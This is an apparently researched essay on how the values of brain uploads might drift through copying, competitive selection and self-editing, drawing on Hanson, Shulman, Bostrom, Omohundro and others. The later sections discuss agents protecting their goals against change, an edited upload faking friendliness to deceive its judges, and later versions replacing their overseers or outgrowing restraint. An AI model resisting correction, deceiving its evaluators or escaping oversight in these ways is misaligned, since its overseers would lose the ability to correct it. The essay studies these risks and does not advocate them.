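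An upload with a well-simulated body would therefore resemble the man with the vasectomy. One whose simulated body produced no testosterone would be more like the cancer patient: it might lose interest in sex within weeks, but it would probably still love its wife, as many such patients do. The evidence should carry over fairly well to a faithful copy. But none of these people lost hunger, sleep, sex and the prospect of death all at once, and nobody knows whether losing them together would have a larger effect than losing each one separately.

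Some sexual feelings might even remain useful. In *The Future of Sex*, Hanson predicts that our distant descendants will design their offspring but will still need to form long alliances. Even if they could see inside a complex mind, they would find no single place that shows its loyalty or ability, so they would have to judge it by what it does. Humans already have many mental habits for testing possible partners, and Hanson expects our descendants to keep using them.

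This is a limited argument about usefulness. People already choose friends and business partners without having sex with them, so minds that needed allies could manage without anything like courtship. Two copies of the same upload would also know a good deal about each other's loyalties from the start. An unedited upload would still have these habits, useful or not, because its original did.

An employer would like to remove some of the desires on the sceptic's list. The participant who expected an unaltered upload to keep all its evolved traits concluded that it would refuse to work for an employer for free, because evolution works strongly against that kind of altruism. This is too strong as a general rule about people. People volunteer, and some give a kidney to a stranger, because feelings that evolved among relatives and neighbours can respond to other people too. But most people want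 something in return for a lifetime of work, and a faithful upload would too.

A desire that no longer serves any purpose can last as long as the mind that has it, but it may disappear from a population. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay which argues that human nature depends on constraints that technology could remove, describes a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, then moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat for the virus, so the parts that did this only slowed down the copying. After 74 rounds, the RNA had shrunk from about 4,500 chemical units to 218. This happened because shorter strands arose by accident and were copied more than longer ones, not because the original strand lost the parts it no longer needed.

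## How would copying and competition change the values of a population of uploads?

Spiegelman's RNA shrank because shorter strands left more copies, and the average values of a population of uploads could change for a similar reason. That average depends on whose brains engineers scan and which uploads people copy most, so it can change a lot even if no individual upload's values do.

### Choosing whom to scan

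Early scans would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would be unusual people. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggested that many of them might be cryonics patients, who arrange to be frozen at death in the hope of revival, because legal permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. If so, the first uploads would start with an unusually strong wish to go on living.

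Feygin and colleagues would choose the first upload for its character. They want someone who cares about other people's welfare, avoids conflict and isn't much interested in power or tradition. They would reject anyone with a conviction for a violent crime, a serious brain injury, or a diagnosis such as antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, because people can make themselves look good on an application form.

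This choice could matter a lot because, according to Hanson, later uploads might not soon outnumber the first ones. If scanning is very expensive compared with copying, or if hardware is cheap enough to run even the earliest uploads very fast, the first few dozen would gain experience and a track record that newcomers couldn't match. Billions of copies of them might then fill almost every job. A single volunteer could have an enormous influence on the whole population's values, whether that person was kind or a company had picked them for their sales figures.

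### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's 1994 argument assumes a world where engineers can emulate brains but can't yet write software as intelligent as a person. Skilled human work is still valuable there, and uploads can do it.

Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and an investor offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her husband and her possessions, so the copy would have to start without them. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Since the copy needs no childhood or law school, whether its life seems worth living to her depends mainly on whether its wages would cover what she considers a decent minimum. If wages are high enough, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan.

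An uploaded lawyer can keep copying herself until the extra lawyers push the wage down to the lowest she would accept for a copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that running an upload costs $10,000 a year and contract lawyers earn $100,000. Anna, Ben and Carla are equally good lawyers, but Anna won't create a copy that earns less than $60,000, while Ben's minimum is $30,000 and Carla's is $12,000. Anna stops making copies when the wage falls to $60,000 and Ben stops at $30,000, but Carla continues until it reaches $12,000. By then, almost every contract lawyer may be a copy of Carla. The typical lawyer now has Carla's attitude to hardship, even though all three lawyers still want what they wanted at the start.

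The argument works even if only a few people think like Carla, as long as there are enough of them that they couldn't all agree to keep wages up. Wages would fall in other professions too. If surgeons still earned well, a copy of Carla could borrow money, train as a surgeon and then make more copies. Hanson expects the process to be slower in creative work, where a million similar minds may have too few different ideas, and in jobs that need a good body, such as cleaning.

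Wages would stop falling when almost no capable upload thought further copies worth making, or when uploads could no longer pay for the hardware they ran on. Hanson accepts that wages would stop falling early if uploads kept today's typical values, since few productive people would work for bare subsistence. But the typical values would change as wages fell, because only uploads willing to accept each lower wage would keep making copies. He concludes that the dominant values would soon be those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values", people who value life even when it is hard or short.

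Investors could speed up this selection. To get their money back, they would look for capable people who don't mind hard conditions, instead of waiting for such people to win out through competition. Once copies of these people filled the population, selection would have removed most of the differences among the first uploads. Further change would depend on how fast uploads' values drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances.

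Hanson thinks copies might also develop some new differences, because a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be distinctive. As evidence, he claims that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart. This evidence is weak, because large twin studies have mostly found the two groups about equally alike in personality.

### What would selection reward?

Uploads buy their copies, so Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that earn the best long-term return on everything they spend, whether on copies, training or rest. He doesn't expect uploads that are as poor as possible, or that simply love making copies, to win in the long run. A lineage that copied wildly would grow for a while and then run short of money. One that never rested might do worse work than one that took Sundays off. Hanson does expect uploads to give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves.

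Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a job costs one unit of money per copy, and nine in ten copies fail, can't pay for their hardware and have to end. Each copy that succeeds earns 20 units. A lineage that sends a hundred copies spends 100 units and expects to get back 200, with about ninety copies ending. A lineage whose members regard each ending as a death will refuse the job, and will fall behind one whose members think of it as like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

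Hanson thinks the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. But an upload that spent money raising a child would have less left for making copies of itself, and an adult copy could start earning at once.

*What If Everyone Was A Clone?* makes some similar predictions as it speculates about a world where humans reproduce by biological cloning. It expects selection against individualists and people who care little about the future, because patient and loyal clans would invest in their next generation. It also imagines extreme codes of honour, under which members who fail might kill themselves to free resources for the clan. The essay relies on the same reasoning, so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows that much of the argument depends on copying and competition rather than on anything special about computers.

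### A thousand clans

In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, published 22 years later, Hanson added a prediction that most ems will be copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. He compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects ems to share the traits common among productive people today, so they would be unusually religious, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and more likely than we are to be married and to get up early.

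Choosing so few people purely for their output would shift the group's values. A thousand people are about one in eight million of the world's population, but no company could test everyone, so suppose companies found people in the top millionth for output. Suppose also that output and devotion to work both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of only 0.2. People in the top millionth are, on average, about five standard deviations above the mean for output, so their average devotion to work would be about 0.2 × 5, or one standard deviation, above the mean. A typical member of the group would be more devoted to work than about 84% of humanity.

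The same calculation also shows the limits of selection. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the differences in devotion, so the thousand would still vary almost as much as any other thousand people. Hanson expects almost all ems to stay close to the range of human variation, as one would expect if they are selected only from existing people.

Hanson predicts one form of selection that no human population has experienced. A successful upload would have to live among huge numbers of copies of itself, so people who can't stand others like themselves would make poor candidates. He also expects selection for personalities that are good at governing their own kind. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks employers would copy the most successful teams whole, which should favour people who get along with their colleagues.

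The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), accused Hanson of not following his own logic. Caplan argued that employers who could copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Much of the book predicts how ems will behave from how ordinary people behave in similar situations. If Caplan is right, those predictions fail, because ems would be too different from ordinary people.

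The disagreement is partly about which people are most productive. Billionaires and heads of state tend not to be humble, and Hanson expects young ems to be more defiant of authority than we are. But a firm needs few leaders and many people to carry out their decisions, so different jobs could easily favour different clans, with docile clans more numerous and ambitious ones in charge. Either way, the average upload would care more about work than the average human does, and the population would end up less like humans in Caplan's version than in Hanson's.

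### How fast would a value spread?

Suppose 1% of uploads have some value, such as a willingness to live on very little, and that each round of copying they leave 10% more copies than the others do. The ratio of their numbers to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. If *p* is their share of the population, then after *n* rounds

*p / (1 − p) = 1.1ⁿ / 99*

They make up half the population when 1.1ⁿ reaches 99, which takes about 48 rounds. After another 48 or so, they make up 99%.

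A small advantage is therefore enough for a value to spread, but the time this takes depends on the length of a round. In human populations a round is a generation, so 48 rounds would take about 1,200 years. Hanson expects the em economy to double roughly every month, mostly because the number of ems grows. If each round took a month, the value would reach half the population in four years.

Caplan calls the evidence for monthly doubling "astoundingly weak". Zoning rules, scarce materials and any task that still needed biological humans would slow growth. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's annual growth rate. If that rate rose from about 3% to 6%, the economy would double every 12 years, and 48 doublings would take almost 600 years.

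Even on Hanson's figures, a 10% advantage might be too small to matter much during the age of em, which he thinks may last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it. After 24 monthly rounds, the type that began at 1% of the population would have reached 9%. But employers who deliberately looked for such uploads could give them a far larger advantage. The type would pass half the population in seven rounds if it left twice as many copies as the others, and in two rounds if it left ten times as many.

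The calculation so far assumes that every copy keeps the value. Now suppose some of the type's copies lose it each round, and that no other upload gains it:

| Share of the type's copies that lose the value each round | Rounds to reach half the population | Share at which the type levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 100% |
| 1% | 55 | 89% |
| 5% | Never | 45% |
| 10% | Never | 0% |

Uploads of this type leave 110 copies for every 100 left by the same number of other uploads. If more than 10 of those 110 copies lose the value, fewer than 100 still have it, and the type declines despite its advantage.

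Human parents pass on their values much less reliably than copying an upload would. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a North American religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group can spread its values only through the children who stay. Hanson also thinks human evolution is now too slow to keep up with social change, and that uploads would reverse this because they could reproduce quickly and accurately.

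Even an accurate copy may inherit values that have drifted since the upload was last copied, because an upload running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 83 years in a month. If employers always copied from the same saved version, selection would work at nearly full strength.

### Would the selected uploads be happy?

This kind of selection favors uploads who agree to exist and who work well, and it favors happy uploads only where happiness makes them work better. Some critics of Hanson's forecast therefore imagine vast numbers of uploads who cling to life without enjoying it. They would work for the bare cost of their hardware, and people would delete them whenever a slightly better worker became available. A recession could kill as many of them as a famine killed among poor farmers.

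Hanson has replied that most animals and most humans in history also lived near subsistence, and he asked one critic whether it would have been better if they had never existed. The critic answered that he would rather those past lives had been better than more numerous. Hanson also said that any competitive world contains a lot of "death", broadly defined, and that whether individuals feel terror depends on how they think about it.

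In the book, Hanson adds that productive people tend to be happier and that ems would usually have a right to suicide. He also argues that pain must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers, because employers today hardly ever use it. Caplan replies in his Econlib review that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them very well. Hanson's best answer is probably that owning slaves brings hardly any extra profit if free ems will work for little more than the cost of their hardware. That removes one motive for slavery, but people could still enslave ems out of cruelty or a wish for obedience.

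If investors copy only minds that agree to a hard life, nearly every upload will say its life is worth living, whatever that life is like, so asking uploads wouldn't settle whether their lives are good. The link between happiness and productivity is better evidence, but it may not hold for uploads because it comes from studying people, most of whom have evenings off and can quit their jobs.

### Shulman's superorganisms

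Hanson's lawyer agrees to copies because she thinks their lives would be worthwhile. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would go further and favour "superorganisms", which are groups of related uploads who would each give up their lives for the group's shared aims.

A superorganism's advantage comes mostly from being able to delete workers who don't object. Shulman thinks that starting each task with a rested copy and deleting it afterwards could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would cooperate.

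When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid another for the computers both need. The advantage Shulman describes is larger. If threefold output meant three times as many copies each round, a superorganism that began as 1% of the population would be more than half of it after five rounds.

Some people may already have the attitudes a superorganism's members would need. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman points out that the thought experiment is about surviving as one's own successor, and a superorganism's members would also have to accept being replaced by a sibling copy. Other people might sacrifice themselves for a cause, as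 soldiers do.

Even a selfish upload might produce loyal descendants. Suppose she creates two copies and cares equally about both. She will want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself, so she has a reason to encourage this, even though she doesn't feel that way about her own siblings.

Members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a short period of work, before their experiences changed what they wanted, so each member's values would hardly drift. But the population as a whole would shift towards whatever values made minds accept deletion.

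Shulman also considers a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for a nation of people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat it as an ordinary round of deletion and replace the losses with copies on captured hardware. Selection for self-sacrifice at work might therefore produce minds that are far more willing to start wars.

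In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values have larger drawbacks and smaller benefits than Shulman supposes. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in nations. Copies that spend years on different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learned into one mind. A lineage that kept returning to the same saved version would lose that learning and innovate less. Minds built for perfect loyalty might also be less agile.

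Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the benefits of a superorganism. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware. This would require some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

Hanson has the stronger argument about group size, because very large groups with identical values have been rare among humans and other animals. The two both expect the population to fill up with minds that accept their own end far more easily than people do now, but they disagree about how much devotion must accompany that acceptance.

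### How much of human life would survive?

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a bleaker outcome. People enjoy humour, music, friendship, sport and parenthood for their own sake, but these tastes may not always help anyone survive or reproduce. The fittest minds in an upload economy might live a life of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", working to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

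Bostrom also imagines people who buy mental services instead of doing the thinking themselves. They might first rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one to make their personal decisions. Each purchase makes sense, but in the end there may be no conscious mind left to benefit.

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this future to Spiegelman's experiment. Sotala fears that humans who shed their tastes and attachments would outcompete those who kept them, much as the shortened RNA displaced the original. (Popular accounts, including Sotala's, give the final strand about 220 units. Spiegelman's own paper reported that 83% of the original had gone by the 74th transfer, which would leave several hundred.)

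A reader of the essay mentioned a closer parallel in software: Tierra, a computer world written in the early 1990s by the biologist Thomas Ray, in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Shorter ones soon evolved, including parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

But neither the RNA nor Ray's programs had to do anything useful for anyone else. Spiegelman supplied the enzyme that did the copying, so the RNA could lose almost everything except what the enzyme needed to recognise it. Uploads would have to work to pay for their hardware. A worker that couldn't understand a customer or cooperate with a colleague would lose its job, so selection would preserve much of human social life as long as it helped with work. Hanson expects the features that support social interaction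 to be among the last to disappear, and interest in art, sex and parenting to weaken first.

Mutations also kept deleting parts of the RNA and the programs, which wouldn't happen to uploads copied exactly. Selection could favour the least musical person among the first thousand, but it couldn't produce a mind with no capacity for music unless somebody scanned or made one. The worst outcomes Bostrom and Sotala describe therefore depend much more on editing than on copying alone.

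### What could stop it?

Governments could limit copying. If each upload could make only one copy every ten years, Carla's descendants would spread about as slowly as a human family. A minimum wage would also weaken the selection. With a legal minimum of $60,000, Carla's copies would gain no advantage from their willingness to live on less, so Anna's copies could compete with them.

Hanson doubts that such rules would last. In 1994 he argued that a ban in one country would only move copying to another, and that even a world government might fail to find copies hidden by encryption. He preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who lost out. He told Gizmodo that minimum wages would put the places that adopted them at a disadvantage. He also said that the higher those wages rose, the harder businesses would try to evade them with hidden copies, so enforcement might have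 to be draconian.

Competition between countries is a much more serious problem if uploads multiply quickly. Suppose one permissive country has 1% of the world's uploads and lets them double every month, while strict rules elsewhere allow one doubling a year. The permissive country would have half the world's uploads in just over seven months. If Caplan is right about growth, and its uploads doubled every 12 years against every 24 elsewhere, reaching half would take about 160 years, which is enough time to negotiate even a difficult treaty.

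Bostrom's solution is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top that is strong enough to control evolution. Shulman thinks superorganisms could make one easier to create. Rival states could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies that each side trusted, and regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Shulman finds it plausible that uploads would try this, because unrestrained competition threatens them too. The same methods could enforce a permanent dictatorship. Selection might also have given uploads "quite inhuman values" by the time they succeeded, so he suggests choosing and testing the earliest uploads for benevolence. Sotala expects every attempt at a singleton to fail.

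Wealth might free some uploads from competitive pressure. Hanson thinks total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so anyone with enough investments could upload, refuse to make copies and live comfortably for ever. But those who refused would make up a shrinking share of the population. In Caplan's reading of the book, biological humans would own so much of the economy that they would ultimately be in charge, which would let them limit copying. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that much cleverer uploads would find a way to take the income from what humans own.

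Sharing wealth equally among uploads could make selection stronger. If every upload received a guaranteed income, a lineage that made a million copies would collect a million incomes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses a related problem, that mass-produced minds might have extremely strong claims to resources. A guaranteed income would therefore need a limit on copying. Copying would also multiply votes, so the limit would have to be in place before the lineages with the most copies became a majority and could vote to remove it.

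The process might also stall for lack of demand. Hanson's argument assumes that uploads arrive before artificial intelligence can do most human work, and he wrote that the upload era would end once AI could match people at a competitive price. That assumption looks much weaker now than it did in 1994 or 2016. AI systems already do a lot of skilled work, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. If AI could do contract law for less than the cost of running Carla, no investor would lend her money for copies. Selection could continue without employers, but it would favour uploads that were rich enough to buy copies and liked having them around.

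## What happens once uploads can be edited?

Editing could create values that no human has ever had, while selection can only spread values that some upload already has. An editor can change many parts of a mind at once and make sure they still work together. An editor can also change values directly. Somebody who knew which circuits made a mother love her son could strengthen or weaken that love in an afternoon, whereas emigration changes what people care about slowly, as a side effect of a new life.

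The results depend on who does the editing. An upload that edits itself chooses the changes based on its current values. If it edits a copy instead, it keeps its own values and can check the result before going further. An owner could edit the upload without asking it, and employers would want changes that have more to do with output than with the upload's welfare. An owner could even remove the upload's objection to edits first, so that it would agree to the rest.

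Owners might be able to make uploads more obedient without understanding the brain. Hanson warned in 1994 that people could combine crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with the ability to rerun an experiment from the same starting point. Suppose one random adjustment in a thousand makes an uploaded clerk more obedient without ruining its work. An owner who tried a thousand adjustments, each on a fresh copy, would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked. With 5,000 tries, the chance would be over 99%. Hanson also pointed out that torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence, and that pirates who stole one copy could turn it into millions of hidden slaves.

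An owner who measured only obedience and output might not notice that the clerk had also lost its affection for its brother. Deliberate editing could therefore also cause a lot of value drift.

### Would a mind refuse to change its goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would try to protect its goals. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who tries to persuade it to adopt the goal of burning them. The agent refuses because it foresees that, with this new goal, it would spend the rest of its existence destroying what it now loves.

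*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the same reasoning in a machine that wants only to make paperclips and starts to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The machine asks which choice would lead to more paperclips. If *u* measures how well the future serves its present goal, it switches to a new goal *v* only if

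*E(u, if it switches to v) > E(u, if it keeps u)*

where *E* is the average it expects. A mind that wants paperclips will usually make more of them than a mind that wants forests, so the machine normally keeps its goal.

An agent might still accept a change to its goals if refusing would serve them worse. A more powerful machine might capture the paperclip maker and order it to start caring about ecosystems. If obeying would leave more paperclips in the world than refusing, the paperclip maker should obey. Uploads with owners could often face this choice. For example, an owner might threaten to delete an uploaded father unless he accepts an edit that halves his love for his daughter. He might agree because he loves her and half that love may do more for her than none.

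Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another exception, in which a mind might give itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its enemies to deter an attack. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes more generally that a rational agent can do worse if others treat it badly because they know it is rational. Unlike people, who can only claim to be vengeful, uploads might be able to prove it by letting others inspect their code.

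In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of each modification and judges the resulting future by its current values. A human-like mind would have trouble meeting either condition.

### A mind that doesn't know its own goals

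People are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years, and an upload would have even less experience to go on when predicting the effects of an edit. People also don't always judge the future by their present values. Someone offered a pill that would make them love a dull job might reason that they would be happy afterwards, judging the pill by the values they would have after taking it. Someone else would find the idea horrible because they would come to love such a job.

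Omohundro discusses a related danger called wireheading, named after rats that gave up food and sex to press a lever that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres. If a chess machine's goal is a high number in its record of wins, it can achieve that by changing the number, which wouldn't help a machine whose goal is to win games. Humans seem to have both kinds of goal. Parents want their children to do well, and they also want the satisfaction of thinking so. Editing would let uploaded parents have that satisfaction even if their children were doing badly, and drug addiction suggests that some people would choose this.

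A mind with many goals may also have good reason to give one up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises a similar argument about survival, on the grounds that surviving could help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping its whole set of goals. The same criticism applies to protecting goals. Suppose a woman loves her sister and also wants, for its own sake, to outdo her. Keeping that desire would help her outdo her sister more often, but it would spoil most of their time together. She might gladly edit it out for the sake of her other values.

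Omohundro expects self-improving systems to make their goals clear before protecting them, and to remove contradictions. One of his examples is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles and waste its energy. For a human-like mind, removing such a contradiction could itself change its values. An upload might prefer an evening with friends to work, work to rest, and rest to an evening with friends. Reversing any one of these preferences gives a consistent ranking:

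| Preference the upload reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Rest over friends | Friends, work, rest |
| Friends over work | Work, rest, friends |
| Work over rest | Rest, friends, work |

An upload with conflicting wants could make them consistent in different ways, each ranking a different want highest. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right way to do this. If there isn't, three copies of the same upload could edit their values and become a socialite, a workaholic and an idler, each with clear goals to defend.

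Omohundro's argument therefore applies much less well to an upload than to a paperclip machine. An upload would probably refuse an edit that made it hate its children, but it would be far less likely to refuse one that made it slightly more patient, ambitious or calm, and people already spend billions on self-improvement.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* retells a thought experiment that shows where such small edits could lead. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that people would if he took it.

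Now somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again.

Suppose Gandhi would be comfortable with falling to 95% of his original reluctance to murder, but no further. He plans to take five pills and stop. But after five pills he is comfortable with losing another five points, so his limit is now 90%. The limit drops with every pill, so he never reaches it. After a hundred pills he has received a hundred million dollars and lost all his reluctance to murder.

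Gandhi did not make an obvious mistake at any one step, but each pill changed both his values and the standard by which he judged the next pill. The same could happen to an upload that accepts a series of edits, each making it a little more productive and a little less attached to its friends.

If Gandhi foresaw the whole series, he would refuse the first pill, or take it only if he could make sure he would stop. The essay suggests that he swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. It calls such a limit a Schelling fence. The number five is arbitrary, but the limit works only if the later Gandhi can't move it. Uploads could build stronger fences than an oath, for example by locking part of their software with a key that somebody else holds. Omohundro is pessimistic about such barriers, because he expects an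 intelligent system that wants to change to treat them as problems to solve.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found a similar danger in a mathematical model. Their agent can earn up to one unit of value at each step, and it counts each step as only *γ* times as important as the one before. Its whole future can therefore be worth at most *1/(1 − γ)*. The agent also chooses slightly badly, and each choice may cost it up to *ε*. An edit that will cause a loss *L* at step *t* seems today to cost only *γᵗ⁻¹L*, so the agent may accept the edit as long as this is no more than *ε*. In the worst case, the loss grows as

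*L = ε / γᵗ⁻¹*

until nothing is left to lose. If *γ* is 0.95 and *ε* is 0.01, for example, the future is worth at most 20 units, and the losses are:

| Step | Worst-case loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 150 | 20 | 100% |

An agent that chose perfectly but had slightly wrong values would be much safer. If its values were off by up to 0.01 at each step, it could lose at most 0.4 units, or 2% of the maximum, however long it ran. Its error would not grow, because it would never make an edit that was harmful according to its own nearly correct values. This is mildly reassuring about copying errors, but less reassuring about uploads, because no human chooses perfectly.

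Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case, and they don't claim that every such agent would do as badly. They also assumed that the agent could edit itself without limit and that nobody would correct it.

### A hundred cautious uploads

Several proposals for editing uploads safely try to provide that correction. Yudkowsky described one in January 2026, in an online debate about advanced AI with Sandberg, the philosopher Max More and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a written summary of the debate, he suggested starting with a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads. They would modify one of the group, observe what changed, and carefully work up to superintelligence, or at least become capable enough to figure out how to make AI safe.

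The evidence for what Yudkowsky said is thin, since the summary quotes only two words of the plan. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who watched the video, doesn't mention the plan and describes Yudkowsky as sceptical about enhancing human brains by merging them with AI. The two accounts are compatible, because a group of uploads could improve one another without merging with AI.

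Such a group might begin by saving a copy of every member. It could then make one small change to one member, Mary, such as letting her hold eight items in mind at once instead of seven. She would live beside an unedited copy for a month while the others put both through the same situations. The group would need the unedited Mary for comparison because a month of experience changes people too. If both Marys became more irritable, the edit would probably not be the cause. If only the edited one did, the group could restore her from the saved copy and try something else.

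Stellar Moments quotes Yudkowsky as arguing for starting with humans because many of them "start out friendly" and people can tell whether they have made a human smarter. The summary goes further and concludes that people could verify whether the friendliness had survived, but that is much harder to test. A puzzle can show that Mary has become smarter, but if she had stopped caring about the others, she would still know exactly what they hoped to see and could fake it.

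Critics of such plans doubt that anyone who doesn't yet know how the brain stores values can make a mind more intelligent without disturbing them. They fear that the group would lose a little of what it valued at every step and notice too late. Supporters reply that a complete theory of human values might take too long, and that each improved upload could help make the next edit more precise. Both sides seem to think some drift is likely, but they disagree mainly about how much.

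The hundred would also differ from one another before anyone edited them. Mindplex reports that Vita-More told the other speakers they were all good people who had known one another for decades, then said, "We're not aligned." If the group included a socialist and a libertarian, an edit that made Mary care more about equality might look like moral progress to one and damage to the other.

### Letting earlier versions judge later ones

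The group would also have to decide which version of itself should approve each edit. Suppose the judges accept any change in values of up to one unit. If each version needs only its predecessor's approval, a hundred edits in the same direction could move Mary's values a hundred units from where they began. Even if the edits were in random directions, her values would typically end up about ten units away. If the original Mary has to approve every version, her values can never end up more than one unit from where they began, as long as she can measure the change.

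Comparing each version with the original also makes small changes easier to see. Suppose each edit lowers the share of a sum of money that Mary gives to charity by one percentage point, and her giving varies from day to day with a standard deviation of six points. If the judges watch each version for twenty days, chance will typically make two versions' averages differ by almost two points, so judges who compare each version with the previous one would usually miss the change. After ten edits, a comparison with the original would show a fall of about ten points, which is hard to miss. The group could also run each version through a thousand such days from a saved starting point. Chance would then typically account for only about a quarter of a point, so the judges could notice the effect of even one edit.

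All this fails if the judges drift too. Suppose they keep running in the same isolated virtual world as Mary while they supervise the project. After ten years, Mary may be eight units from her original and the judges seven units from theirs in the same direction. They would see a difference of one unit and approve.

Storing the judges and waking a fresh copy of each for every decision would keep them from drifting, much as Shulman would keep resetting his weapons inspectors. But it would also keep them from learning anything. After thousands of edits, they might understand the latest Mary about as well as a medieval monk would understand a modern nurse, whom he might condemn for missing her prayers without ever asking how she treats her patients. Intermediate versions could explain later ones to earlier ones, but then the judges would depend on interpreters who had drifted themselves.

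A much cleverer Mary might also persuade her judges to approve anything. Their verdict would count only if somebody enforced it. Later versions of Mary might decide that the stored judges were prejudiced and vote to replace them with more recent copies. The gradual drift in the Gandhi example would then start again, because the judges' own values would shift with each replacement.

People often approve of how their own values have changed, but this may not show that drift is harmless. In a 2025 online discussion of a proposal to make advanced AI safe by basing it on uploads, one participant argued that people approve mostly because they are judging by their new values. The participant guessed that only about a tenth of the approval reflects changes that people's earlier selves would have endorsed. Nobody can test this guess by asking a human's earlier self, but a saved copy of an upload would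 make that possible.

The researcher who made the proposal expected a typical upload to care at least a little about its original, and thought some uploads could agree with their originals almost perfectly. But he expected close agreement to break down eventually in most cases, because uploads would drift unless people took steps to prevent it. An upload would have to keep studying its original just to know what the original still wanted.

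### What if a rival is less careful?

Another participant in the same discussion thought competition would defeat any cautious approach, and gave the example of a company that uses only faithful uploads competing with one that builds custom minds from scratch. The custom minds could keep a million items in working memory instead of about seven, split into several personalities and rejoin, and write complex software at the first attempt. They would be much cleverer than any human and have little in common with one.

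This is a serious worry because small improvements compound. If a cautious group makes one edit a month and each edit improves its members' work by 1%, their work will be about 13% better after a year. If a careless group makes one edit a day with the same effect, its members' work will be nearly 38 times better. The careless group would also break some of its members' minds, but it could discard those and restore saved copies.

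The researcher who proposed using uploads thought the cautious company could still win. Governments might ban reckless modification. Careful uploads might find ways to improve themselves almost as quickly as reckless ones, so that a modest head start would be enough. Or the careful uploads might become clever enough to cooperate and stop the rival.

Running faster could shorten the delays that caution causes. For uploads running at 1,000 times human speed, a month of watching Mary would take about 43 minutes of calendar time. A careless rival could run just as fast, so this helps mainly when both sides are waiting for something else, such as new computers or the results of a physical experiment. Careful uploads could also write better software tools instead of editing their minds. Tools might give them some of the rival's advantages, though a large database is a poor substitute for the ability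 to think about a million things at once.

A ban on reckless editing would be as hard to enforce as a ban on copying. Even a successful group of cautious uploads could become dangerous. Human morality works fairly well among people of roughly equal power, because a bully has to worry about everyone else. If the hundredth edit made Mary a thousand times more capable than the other ninety-nine uploads in the group, then even if her values had hardly changed, they might have no way to restrain her.

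### Would anyone know how to edit a brain?

This race can begin only when there are edits worth making, which Hanson thinks could take a long time. He compares uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer. The person moving it has to understand the language it is written in, but not how the program works. Someone could move a million lines of code this way without knowing which line to change to make the program more generous.

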